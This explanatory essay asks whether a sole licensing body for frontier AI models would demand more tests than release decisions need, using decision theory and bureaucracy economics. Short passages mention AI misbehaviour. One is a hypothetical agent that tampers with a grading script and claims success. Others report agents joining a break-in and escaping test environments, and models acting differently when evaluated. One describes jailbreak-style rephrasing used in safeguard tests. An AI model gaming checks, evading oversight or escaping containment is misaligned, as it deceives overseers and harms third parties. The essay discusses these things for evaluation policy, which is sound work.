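# Over-testing and compliance burden under a single licensing or evaluation body for frontier AI

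## Who tests frontier models, and what a single licensing body would do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of text, code and images, then release them as chatbots, as services that other firms build on, or as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model that can repair a company's software can often find security flaws in it too, which is one reason several governments want such models tested before public release. Some lawmakers and company heads go further and want a single public body with the power to block a release. One objection is that a body without rivals would require more tests than its decisions need, adding expense and delay for developers and the people waiting for their products.

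In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They deliberately wrote "could" because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A regulator therefore has to choose which models to test on other grounds, and they suggest starting with the amount of computing power used in training. They concede that their definition is too loose for a statute. The threshold affects the burden on developers, because a body that sets it also decides how many models it gets to test.

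### What evaluators test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what harm a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues list helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm, and evading human control. They also describe an early test of this kind, in which researchers built an agent on a language model and gave it access to the internet, the ability to run code, hardware documentation and remote control of an automated laboratory. In some cases the model did not refuse to outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

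In a safeguard test, the tester assumes the model has dangerous knowledge and checks whether a user can get at it. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. The tester rewrites one such request in several hundred ways (as a scene in a novel, in a rarely spoken language, split into parts that each look harmless) and counts how many versions get a usable answer.

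Tests of behaviour look at what a model does when it has room to choose. To test for deception, an evaluator might give an agent a programming task that no honest solution can complete, then check whether the agent admits failure or tampers with the marking script and claims success. The final answer alone is a poor guide to how the agent behaved. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads every step will find it. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, more than 700 agents running on two of its models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com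 IA*, from the Portuguese outlet ECO, 2026).

### Licence, certification, audit and review

Test results can be used in licensing, certification, audits and voluntary reviews, which have different legal effects. A licence permits an activity that would otherwise be illegal. Certification is an organization's statement that a product or firm meets a standard, and a firm may sell without it unless the law or its customers require it. An audit is an outsider's check on whether a firm followed a rule or its own policy. It ends in a report and gives no permission. In a voluntary review, the developer shows a model to the government or another reviewer before release, but may legally release it whatever the reviewer finds.

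Anderljung and colleagues rank some of these arrangements by how strongly they bind firms. They treat voluntary certification as a form of self-regulation and expect it not to be enough. Beyond it, they discuss a supervisor that finds and punishes breaches after they happen, and a licence that firms would need before deploying frontier models, and perhaps before developing them. One arrangement can turn into another. For example, if a legislature bans the sale of uncertified models, the certificate becomes a licence.

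A licence does not have to depend on tests. When it does, the result is what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The definition excludes a duty to test and report that gives the regulator no power to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell's example of such a duty is Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required American developers to report certain test results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

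The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A firm tests a new molecule on animals, then on people without the disease to check for basic toxicity (phase I), then on patients to check safety and efficacy (phases II and III). The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The firm then submits a very large dossier, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. It may order further trials after approval.

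Carpenter and Ezell argue that under this design the regulator probably sets a higher standard for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would. Most of the cost lies in those tests, and very little in the agency's decision. They also argue that a firm planning more products has strong reasons to maintain a good reputation with the regulator, which can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would be in much the same position, and might well run a test that the body had only suggested.

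Carpenter and Ezell do not judge whether approval regulation is efficient for drugs, and they doubt that it transfers easily to AI. They doubt this because a model that its developer keeps changing is not a well-defined product like a molecule, and because its possible harms are much less well understood than a drug's.

### Writing the tests, running them, deciding on release

Any licensing regime for frontier models involves three jobs: writing the tests and setting the passing result, running the tests on the model, and deciding whether to allow its release. One body may do all three, or the work may be divided, as with drugs, where the firm runs the trials and the FDA sets many of the rules and decides whether to approve the drug.

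The division between choosing tests and running them affects who bears the burden of each added test. A body that runs its own evaluations must supply the staff and computing power for each one, while a body that only writes the list of required tests can add to it with little effort. A contractor that only runs tests may welcome more work but has no authority to require it.

People in Washington already disagree about how far to separate the jobs. An executive order of June 2026 gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, authority over the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and over which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outsider with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally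 funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money, act as assessors between the developers and the agencies. The agencies would keep the final authorisation. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

### The position in December 2026

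No American law requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, though federal officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new ones, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain*. Federal review is voluntary. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that includes a promise of external auditors. Some states have passed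 laws. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Congress has passed none of the frontier bills before it. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but as of early December there was no agreement on what a federal law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

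The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the sole enforcer of the European Union's binding duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them. This is not a licensing system, because developers can release a model without the Commission's prior consent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and in early November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter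 #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners complain that the checking is thin because the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves.

A bill now in the House of Representatives comes closer to creating a single body, meaning an organisation whose consent a developer needs and cannot get from anyone else. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could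 be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who can stop a release |
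|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the United States | The FDA, drawing on scientific practice | The firm | The FDA |
| US voluntary review | The NSA and other federal agencies | Federal agencies | The developer alone |
| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer and its outside experts, under general duties | The developer and outside experts; the Commission may run its own | The Commission, by restricting access; no prior consent needed |
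| American AI Security Act (bill) | The Commerce Department sets the rules, in coordination with the NSA and others | The NSA, with the developer's own test results before it | The NSA, unless the review overruns |

### The argument that a single body over-tests

Over-testing means requiring a test whose expected benefit to the release decision is smaller than its total burden, including delay. The argument for expecting a single body to over-test has five premises.

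1. The body gains from more testing, or bears little of its cost. The gain could be a larger budget, more staff or more income from fees. But the premise can hold without any such ambition, because under approval regulation the developer pays for most of the experiments, and an official who adds one to the list is spending somebody else's money.

2. Politicians and the public blame the body for harm more than for delay. If it allows a model that it should have held back, and someone uses the model in an attack, there are victims and a signature on the approval. If it blocks or delays a model that it should have released, the losers are people who would have benefited, and most of them never learn of it.

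3. The developer cannot go to another body. Developers can at present limit what outside evaluators see, or dispense with their services. A sole licensing body would turn that relation round: a developer that thought a test pointless could run it anyway, argue, or keep the model off the market.

4. The body's overseers cannot tell needed tests from unneeded ones. Legislators, ministers and judges might restrain a wasteful agency if they could see the waste. With drugs they get some help from settled science, since regulators know most of what can go wrong, damage to the liver for instance, and have statistics for measuring it. For frontier models much of that knowledge is missing, and where the benchmarks are secret, as the NSA's are, few outsiders can even read the tests.

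5. Nothing in the evaluators' profession holds the body back. An established profession may teach its members to stop testing once no plausible result would change the decision. Evaluators of AI have had little time to settle such habits. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November for a workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies, asks which qualifications they should have and who could grade them.

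Therefore the body over-tests.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so it allows for many reviews in which every test is worthwhile. The premises about budgets and blame give the motive for over-testing, and either might be enough alone. Each of the remaining premises rules out one check on that motive: a rival body, an informed overseer, or the evaluators' own standards. If any of these checks works well in practice, the argument is much weaker, even where the motive is real.

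An agency can also test too little. Some critics of the American testing centre fear that closer ties to the White House will lead officials to alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the industry.

The argument also does not follow from Carpenter and Ezell's point that firms test more under a regulator with a veto. A developer left to itself may test too little, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In that case, some of the tests a licensing body added would be worth their cost. Even if the number of tests doubled after licensing began, that would not settle whether the added tests were excessive without an estimate of how much they improved the licensing decision.

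## When a test is more than needed

Decision theory has a standard way to estimate how much a test improves a decision. Before the test, an official picks the release option that looks best given what she knows. After seeing the result, she may pick another. The value of the test is the expected gain from being able to change the decision. If no possible result would change it, the test's value is zero.

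The idea dates from about 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites the statisticians Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa for early versions of it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives a medical version, that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

### The formula

Health agencies often have to approve a cancer drug now or wait for more data from a trial that is still running. Britain's agency, NICE, appraised 229 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022, and in 69% of cases fewer than half of the patients in the trial had died, so nobody yet knew how long the drug would keep people alive. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, sets out how to work out whether the wait is worthwhile. With the letters changed to suit a release decision,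 the formula is:

V = E[ max E(B(d) | x) ] − max E(B(d))

- d is the decision, either to release the model or to hold it back.
- B(d) is the net benefit of that decision to everyone, in money.
- x is the result of the test, a pass or a fail.
- E(B(d)) is the average net benefit of decision d over everything that might be true of the model, weighted by probability.
- E(B(d) | x) is the same average, recalculated once the result is in.
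- "max" means choosing whichever decision has the higher average.
- The outer E averages over the possible results, because nobody knows the result when deciding whether to run the test.
- V is the value of the test, the worth of the decision with the test minus its worth without it.

The costs then come off:

N = V − (F + S + K + T)

F is the evaluator's fee, S the staff time at the developer and the licensing body, K the computing power, and T the cost of delay. If N is negative, requiring the test is over-testing.

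Vervaart measures the loss from delay by the benefit patients would have had from the drug in the meantime. He also points out that which costs count depends on who is deciding. For example, if a manufacturer has already committed the money to finish a trial, an agency acting for society can leave that money out. The definition of over-testing used here counts everyone's costs, so a body that looked only at its own spending could think a test was cheap even though the developer was losing weeks of sales.

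### One model and two tests

A hypothetical model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth $5bn if it is safe and costs $50bn if it is not, and holding it back is worth nothing either way. Releasing it untested is worth 0.98 × $5bn − 0.02 × $50bn = $3.9bn on average, so if no test exists, the body should allow the release.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 980 are safe, and 931 of those pass. Of the 20 dangerous models, 16 fail and 4 pass. The models that pass are worth releasing. Releasing the 65 that fail would gain $245bn from the 49 safe ones and lose $800bn from the 16 dangerous ones, so the body should hold them back. The average value per model rises from $3.9bn to 0.931 × $5bn − 0.004 × $50bn = $4.455bn, so the test is worth $555m per model.

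Whether the test is worth requiring depends on its cost. If the $3.9bn would come in evenly over a year, each week of delay costs $75m. With another $20m for fees, staff and computing power, a four-week test costs $320m and is worth requiring, but an equally accurate eight-week test costs $620m and is not.

Suppose the body also requires a second test, equally good and independent of the first, for every model that passes. Most models that pass the first test and fail the second are safe. Averaged over all models, releasing this group brings an expected gain of $0.233bn and an expected loss of $0.16bn, so release is still the better choice. The second test therefore cannot change the decision and would have no value even if it were free. A body that blocked every model that failed it would lose an average of about $73m per model.

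*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a rule that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Applied to model releases, the rule says the body should hold a model back if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 / (1 + G/L), where G is the harm avoided by holding back a dangerous model and L is the loss from holding back a safe one. Here G is $50bn and L is $5bn, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. If the harm is $200bn instead, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

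| Results so far | Probability that the model is dangerous | Better choice if the harm is $50bn | Better choice if the harm is $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Release | Release |
| One pass | 0.4% | Release | Release |
| One fail | 25% | Hold back | Hold back |
| One pass and one fail | 6.4% | Release | Hold back |

With a harm of $200bn, the second test can change the decision and adds about $0.41bn of value per model, although the test itself is the same. Two officials could agree on its accuracy, its price and the 2%, and still disagree about whether it is wasteful because one of them expects a worse disaster. Disputes about over-testing are often about the size of the harm. A regulator who expects more blame for one kind of error than for the other will also act as if the harm were larger or smaller than it is. In this example, the first test has value only if the harm exceeds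 about $15bn. After one pass, a second test has value only if the harm exceeds $73bn, and after two passes, the threshold for a third is $345bn.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a test is worth doing. If the disease is very unlikely, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and if it is very likely, even a negative result would not rule it out. The test can affect what the doctor does only when the probability of disease is between those two thresholds. For the invented test and a harm of $50bn, the range is 0.6% to 32%. One pass takes the model down to 0.4%, just below that range.

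After one failure, a model's probability is 25%, which is inside the range where a retest has value. If the model passes the retest, the probability falls to 6.4% and release becomes the better choice. The option to retest is worth $73m averaged over all models, and about $1.1bn for a model that has failed. A developer who asks for a second chance therefore has a good case if the harm is $50bn. If the harm is $200bn, the retest is pointless because passing it would not justify release.

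An official who asks of each test separately whether it could change the decision can reject a worthwhile testing plan. The second test is worth nothing if it is the last one. But if the body runs a third test whenever the second produces a fail, the two extra tests together are worth about $116m per model. A pass followed by two fails puts the probability of danger at 52%, far above the threshold. Only about 50 models in 1,000 would need the third test.

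### Redundant tests

The example assumes that the two tests are independent, so the second has the usual 80% chance of catching a dangerous model that the first missed. Real tests often share prompts, methods and blind spots. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives a formula for the joint results of two tests, with a term for how far those results move together. If the correlation is halfway between none and the maximum, the second test catches only 40% of the dangerous models that the first missed. For a harm of $200bn, this reduces the second test's value from $0.41bn to about $0.20bn. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models but still raise false alarms independently, the value falls to about $0.09bn.

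Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A licensing body could therefore require twenty dependent tests and learn about as much as it would from five independent ones.

There is good evidence that the benchmarks developers publish overlap. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest with a typical error of about four points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly reports that only 12 of 54 benchmarks added independent information at its chosen correlation cut-off of 0.7.

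A licensing body should be careful about cutting its list on this evidence. An error of four points is small when comparing models, but it could decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. Safety tests may also overlap less than tests of ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same ability mostly agree, but the correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, is often close to zero or negative. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was one of the 12 independent benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. The correlations alone cannot show whether agreement is low because safety has many separate parts, each needing its own test, or because some of the tests are poor.

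### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A redundant test regains some value if the potential harm is large enough. But a test that safe and dangerous models fail equally often has no value however large the harm, because its result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers and evaluators often report the share of attacks that succeed. A method of attack that succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and safe models has an impressive success rate, but its failure against a model is no evidence that the model is safe.

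A test can easily measure something close to the danger instead of the danger itself. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. Suppose an evaluator is worried that a model could discover new security flaws, and sets a task in which the model uses a flaw to obtain hidden information. The model may do this well without any original research, so the test measures its skill at exploiting flaws and doesn't show whether it can discover them. The paper proposes designing a test by starting from the decision it is meant to inform.

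Sometimes the right test is too dangerous to run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators can instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Drug regulators also rely on substitutes, approving many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Kaur notes that a substitute supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. Drug researchers can eventually check whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival, but evaluators have no comparable way to check the exam.

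In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined a claim that chatbots could help students with no scientific training start a pandemic, and found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. A test that fails any model for repeating such material would fail models that add nothing to the risk. A test therefore needs to measure how much risk a model adds beyond what is possible with public sources. The comparison covers chatbots from 2023, so it doesn't show what newer models add.

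A useful test can also stop being useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish evaluations from real use and behave differently in the two. In the worked example, with a harm of $50bn, the first test loses all its value once it catches fewer than about a quarter of dangerous models. The body might still require it for years, because it would keep producing passes and fails.

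### Tests out of proportion to the risk

Some tests measure the right thing and add new information, but take more time or money than that information is worth. The eight-week test above is an example. The usual remedy is to run the faster, less expensive tests first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes running benchmarks on every model and using expert red teams, which are more accurate but slower and more expensive, only if the benchmark score suggests high potential for misuse. This works only if the benchmarks reliably flag dangerous models, because red teams would never test a model that scored low.

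The body may learn little about rare harms, even from a very large test. Kaur considers an evaluator who is unsure whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. After 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, with no harmful answer, the odds that the model has the higher rate fall by only 23%. If the higher rate is one in 100, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds. If it is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 are not enough to do so. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

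One alternative is a more skilful attack. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of their previous value. A simple benchmark for the one-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. Still, the calculation shows that a body worried about a rare catastrophe should pay for better tests before longer ones.

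A compliance burden can be heavy without any over-testing. If the harm is $200bn, the first test in the worked example is worth almost $3bn, so it would be worthwhile even at a cost of $1bn, though a developer could reasonably complain about the expense. A $50,000 questionnaire that no official will use is over-testing, even though the expense is trivial for a developer. The burden also includes filing, record-keeping and secure storage, which may be excessive even if every test is justified.

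### Deterrence, learning and hindsight

Some tests never change a release decision but may do good in other ways. For example, developers might take more care because they know a test is coming. Suppose a second test never affects a release, but the prospect of it reduces the share of dangerous models from 3% to 2%. With the first test still in place and a harm of $50bn, that reduction is worth about $150m per model.

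But a developer will worry about a test that cannot stop its product only if a bad result has some other consequence, such as bad publicity or the loss of the regulator's goodwill, which Carpenter and Ezell consider valuable to any firm with more products to come. If deterrence is the purpose, random checks might achieve much of it at a lower cost. Making every developer take the test before release is still over-testing on the definition used here, which counts only the benefit to the release decision, though the test might be worth its cost as an inspection.

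Learning is a stronger reason to run extra tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a benchmark can be useful even when its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails or whether the model saw the questions in training, and the scores influence what developers try to improve. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a theoretical model of testing over a series of AI models. Evaluators estimate how dangerous AI has become from the most severe danger that any test has detected. This estimate can be too low but never too high, and it falls further behind if nobody has built tests for the next level of danger. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spending some money on tests for dangers that today's models probably do not pose. Such a test is almost worthless for today's release decision but could matter a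 great deal for one made two years from now. They thought in 2024 that far too little was being invested in this kind of testing.

A test meant for learning does not usually have to delay a release. Vervaart distinguishes approving a drug while research continues from withholding it until the research is finished, and considers waiting more appropriate if approval would be hard to reverse. The same distinction applies to AI. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take back the copies. A test that could safely wait until after release for a model on the developer's servers may therefore be needed before the weights are published.

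Research postponed until after approval may never happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A regulator with that record has some reason to insist on the research while it can still refuse approval.

The fair way to judge a test is by whether it was worth requiring given what the body knew at the time, not by how things turned out. In the worked example, 935 of 1,000 models pass the first test, and the body would have released them without it. Another 49 are safe models that it holds back by mistake. The test is therefore useless or harmful in 984 cases out of 1,000, but it is still worth $555m per model because of the other 16. Likewise, catching one dangerous model does not prove that a test was worth requiring.

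### Where frontier models fit the calculation badly

The example so far has a fixed product, a known probability and a harm that the body can prevent by refusing a licence. Drugs roughly fit this description. Carpenter and Ezell identify several ways in which frontier AI differs from it, and each affects the calculation.

One difficulty is defining the product being tested. In a drug trial, researchers can combine data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas further training or a new tool can change an AI model's risks. The body can retest after every change and pay for a full test each time, or rely on old results that may no longer apply. It has to guess which changes are large enough to justify another test.

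Holding back a model may not make it harmless. A rejected drug is unlikely to hurt anyone, but somebody might steal an unreleased model, which is why Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some development should need approval as well. Suppose a dangerous model still does $20bn of damage on average after the body has refused to license it. The first test in the worked example is then worth $235m instead of $555m, because refusal prevents less of the harm. Some of the money for testing might be better spent on security.

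Responsibility is also spread among many organisations. Often one company trains a model and another turns it into a product, and the second may add tools or change the safeguards. A test at the developer can miss a danger that arises later, which lowers the 80% in the example. Testing every company that uses the model would catch more but multiply the cost, and many of those companies lack the expertise and model access that thorough testing requires.

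Harm from a frontier model may also spread. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of these models as potentially contagious, and think international agreement on rules would matter far more than it does for drugs. Harm that spreads is larger, so tests that could prevent it are more valuable. But it may also start with a model developed in another country, outside the body's control. The body's tests don't reduce that part of the risk, so an estimate of their value should leave it out.

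Carpenter and Ezell argue that perhaps the most important obstacle is that AI evaluation lacks large samples and well-defined risks. They distinguish cases where people can list the possible harms but cannot give them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, from cases where people cannot even list the harms.

The first problem is more manageable, because the body does not need an exact probability to decide whether a test is worthwhile. In the worked example, a test that costs $320m in total is worth requiring if the probability of danger is anywhere between about 1.4% and 30%. People who disagree about the exact figure might still agree that it falls in that range. The body can repeat the calculation with several estimates of the harm. If the test is worth its cost under all of them, the missing probability does not matter much.

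This does not work for a harm nobody has imagined, because nobody can say what share of such cases a test would catch. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Adding more tests of familiar dangers would not have helped. Broader research might help, but its value is largely guesswork. Carpenter and Ezell expect some of these obstacles to shrink as testing improves, and they do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, but lists preparations governments should make before applying it to frontier models.

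Uncertainty of this kind does not necessarily justify assuming the worst and testing as much as possible. Carpenter and Ezell warn against basing decisions on the most terrible outcome anyone can imagine, and the formula gives another reason to be wary of this approach. In the worked example, if the harm is greater than about $1.2 trillion, even a model that has passed the first test is too dangerous to release. The body should hold the model back whether it passes or fails, so the first test on its own is worth nothing.

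## Bureaus that gain from a larger budget

A licensing body could estimate the value of every test correctly and still require too many, because extra tests bring it money and staff. Economists have studied this concern about bureaus in general. A bureau is a non-profit organisation that depends on a sponsor's grant or compulsory fees rather than on sales to willing buyers. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968), who had worked as an analyst at the US Department of Defense, asked what follows if the head of a bureau wants the largest budget available. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials corrected market failures selflessly, as Weimer (2013) recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*.

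Niskanen argued that an official's salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget, as does the official's ability to make changes. Even an official with purely public-spirited aims would therefore want a larger budget.

### How the model works

In his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, Niskanen developed this into a formal theory of how much a bureau produces. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, gives the formulas. The bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a quantity of output in return for a lump sum. If the output is tests on a frontier model, the two quantities that matter are:

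B = aQ − bQ²

C = cQ + dQ²

- Q is the number of tests.
- B is the most the sponsor would pay for Q tests, which is also what they are worth to it.
- a is roughly the value of the first test, and b sets how fast the value of further tests falls.
- C is the lowest possible cost of running Q tests.
- c is roughly the cost of the first test, and d sets how fast costs rise as good evaluators become harder to find.

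One more test adds about a − 2bQ to the total value and c + 2dQ to the total cost. Further testing is worthwhile until these two amounts are equal, so the efficient number of tests is Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d)).

A bureau that wants the largest budget runs more tests than the efficient number. Its early tests are worth more than they cost, and it can spend that surplus on later tests that cost more than they are worth. It has to stop when costs use up the whole budget, which happens when aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², or Q = (a − c) / (b + d). This is exactly twice the efficient number. If additional tests stop having value to the sponsor before then, the bureau stops at Q = a / (2b), because further tests would shrink its budget.

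Suppose a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 0.5, in thousands of dollars. The efficient number is 20 tests, which are worth $1.6m and cost $1m. The bureau runs 40, which are worth $2.4m and cost $2.4m. The fortieth test adds about $21,000 of value and almost $80,000 of cost. The bureau doesn't reach the other limit, at 50 tests, because its budget can't cover more than 40.

This bureau runs every test at the lowest possible cost and spends its whole budget on tests. Niskanen pointed out that a cost-effectiveness study would reveal no wasted resources there, because the waste consists entirely of running too many tests. Only a bureau that reaches the other limit has money left over, which he called "fat", and it has no reason to help anyone find it.

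Niskanen also expected bureaus to have allies among their suppliers. In his numerical example, the bureau produces two-thirds more than a competitive industry would. Consumers gain nothing overall, but the suppliers' surplus (what they earn above the least they would accept) is almost three times as large as it would be under competition. For a body that tests AI models, the suppliers would be evaluation companies and the few specialists who can design a good biosecurity test. They would have a financial interest in a longer list of required tests.

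### What the sponsor can see and refuse

The doubling depends on the sponsor having to accept the bureau's offer of 40 tests for $2.4m or get none. The sponsor accepts because the package is worth to it exactly what it costs. If it knew it could have 20 tests for $1m, it would order those instead. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau prevents this by exaggerating the cost of any smaller quantity.

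Conybeare's main criticism is that few bureaus have this much bargaining power. Suppose the sponsor pays a single price per test and decides how many to buy. The bureau in the example then covers its costs only up to 24 tests, at $52,000 each, so it runs a fifth too many tests instead of twice the right number. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling how bureaus and legislatures bargain. They find that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily produce too much, and that how the legislature chooses to oversee them matters more than their ambition.

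Much therefore depends on what happens if the sponsor rejects the offer. Conybeare describes work by Romer and Rosenthal on bureaus that put a spending proposal to voters, who get a fixed lower sum if they reject it. Actual spending exceeded the competitive level, particularly when the fixed sum was less than the typical voter wanted. A licensing law could put Congress in a similar position. If no model may go on sale without the body's consent, refusing its budget could stop all releases, and Congress might pay for unneeded tests to avoid that. The American AI Security Act would weaken this threat, because a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

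Legislators would probably hear a lot about how testing burdens developers, because a few large AI companies can send lobbyists to describe the delays. The companies have reason to exaggerate, but Congress could at least compare their figures with the body's.

The value of the tests is harder for legislators to judge. In Niskanen's model, the sponsor knows what it wants and lacks only the bureau's knowledge of costs. But a legislature deciding whether a fifth cyber test is needed may have nobody to ask except the body that proposes to run it. If the body in the example persuades legislators that every test is worth $20,000 more than it is, a rises to 120 and the number of tests rises from 40 to 53. Niskanen expected bureaus to spend a significant part of their time on this sort of promotion, citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" regardless of the expense.

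Niskanen's result applies to the number of tests per model only if the body's budget grows with that number. A legislature might instead fund the body according to the number of reviews it completes. A body that wanted a larger budget would then have a reason to bring more models under review, perhaps by lowering the computing threshold, and to finish each review quickly. It might run too few tests on the most dangerous models and far too many on harmless ones. If funding depended on the number of dangerous capabilities discovered, the body might favour thorough tests but announce discoveries on weak evidence.

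### What officials want

Niskanen came to doubt his assumption about motives. Weimer, his student, recalls that Niskanen was troubled that under it, bureaus in the most common case produced too much but wasted nothing. In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that managers care about the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. Niskanen took up the idea the next year and called this gap the "discretionary budget". A company's managers can pay themselves part of such a surplus as profit. Civil-service rules forbid officials to do that, so they take it as perks, including an easier life with less pressure on staff.

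A bureau that cared only about its discretionary budget would choose the efficient number of tests, the Q at which B − C is largest. In the example it would run 20 tests, collect the $1.6m they are worth to the sponsor and keep $600,000 of slack. The developer would face no unnecessary tests, though each might take longer and cost more than it should. Niskanen's revised official cares about both output and slack, so the bureau would run between 20 and 40 tests.

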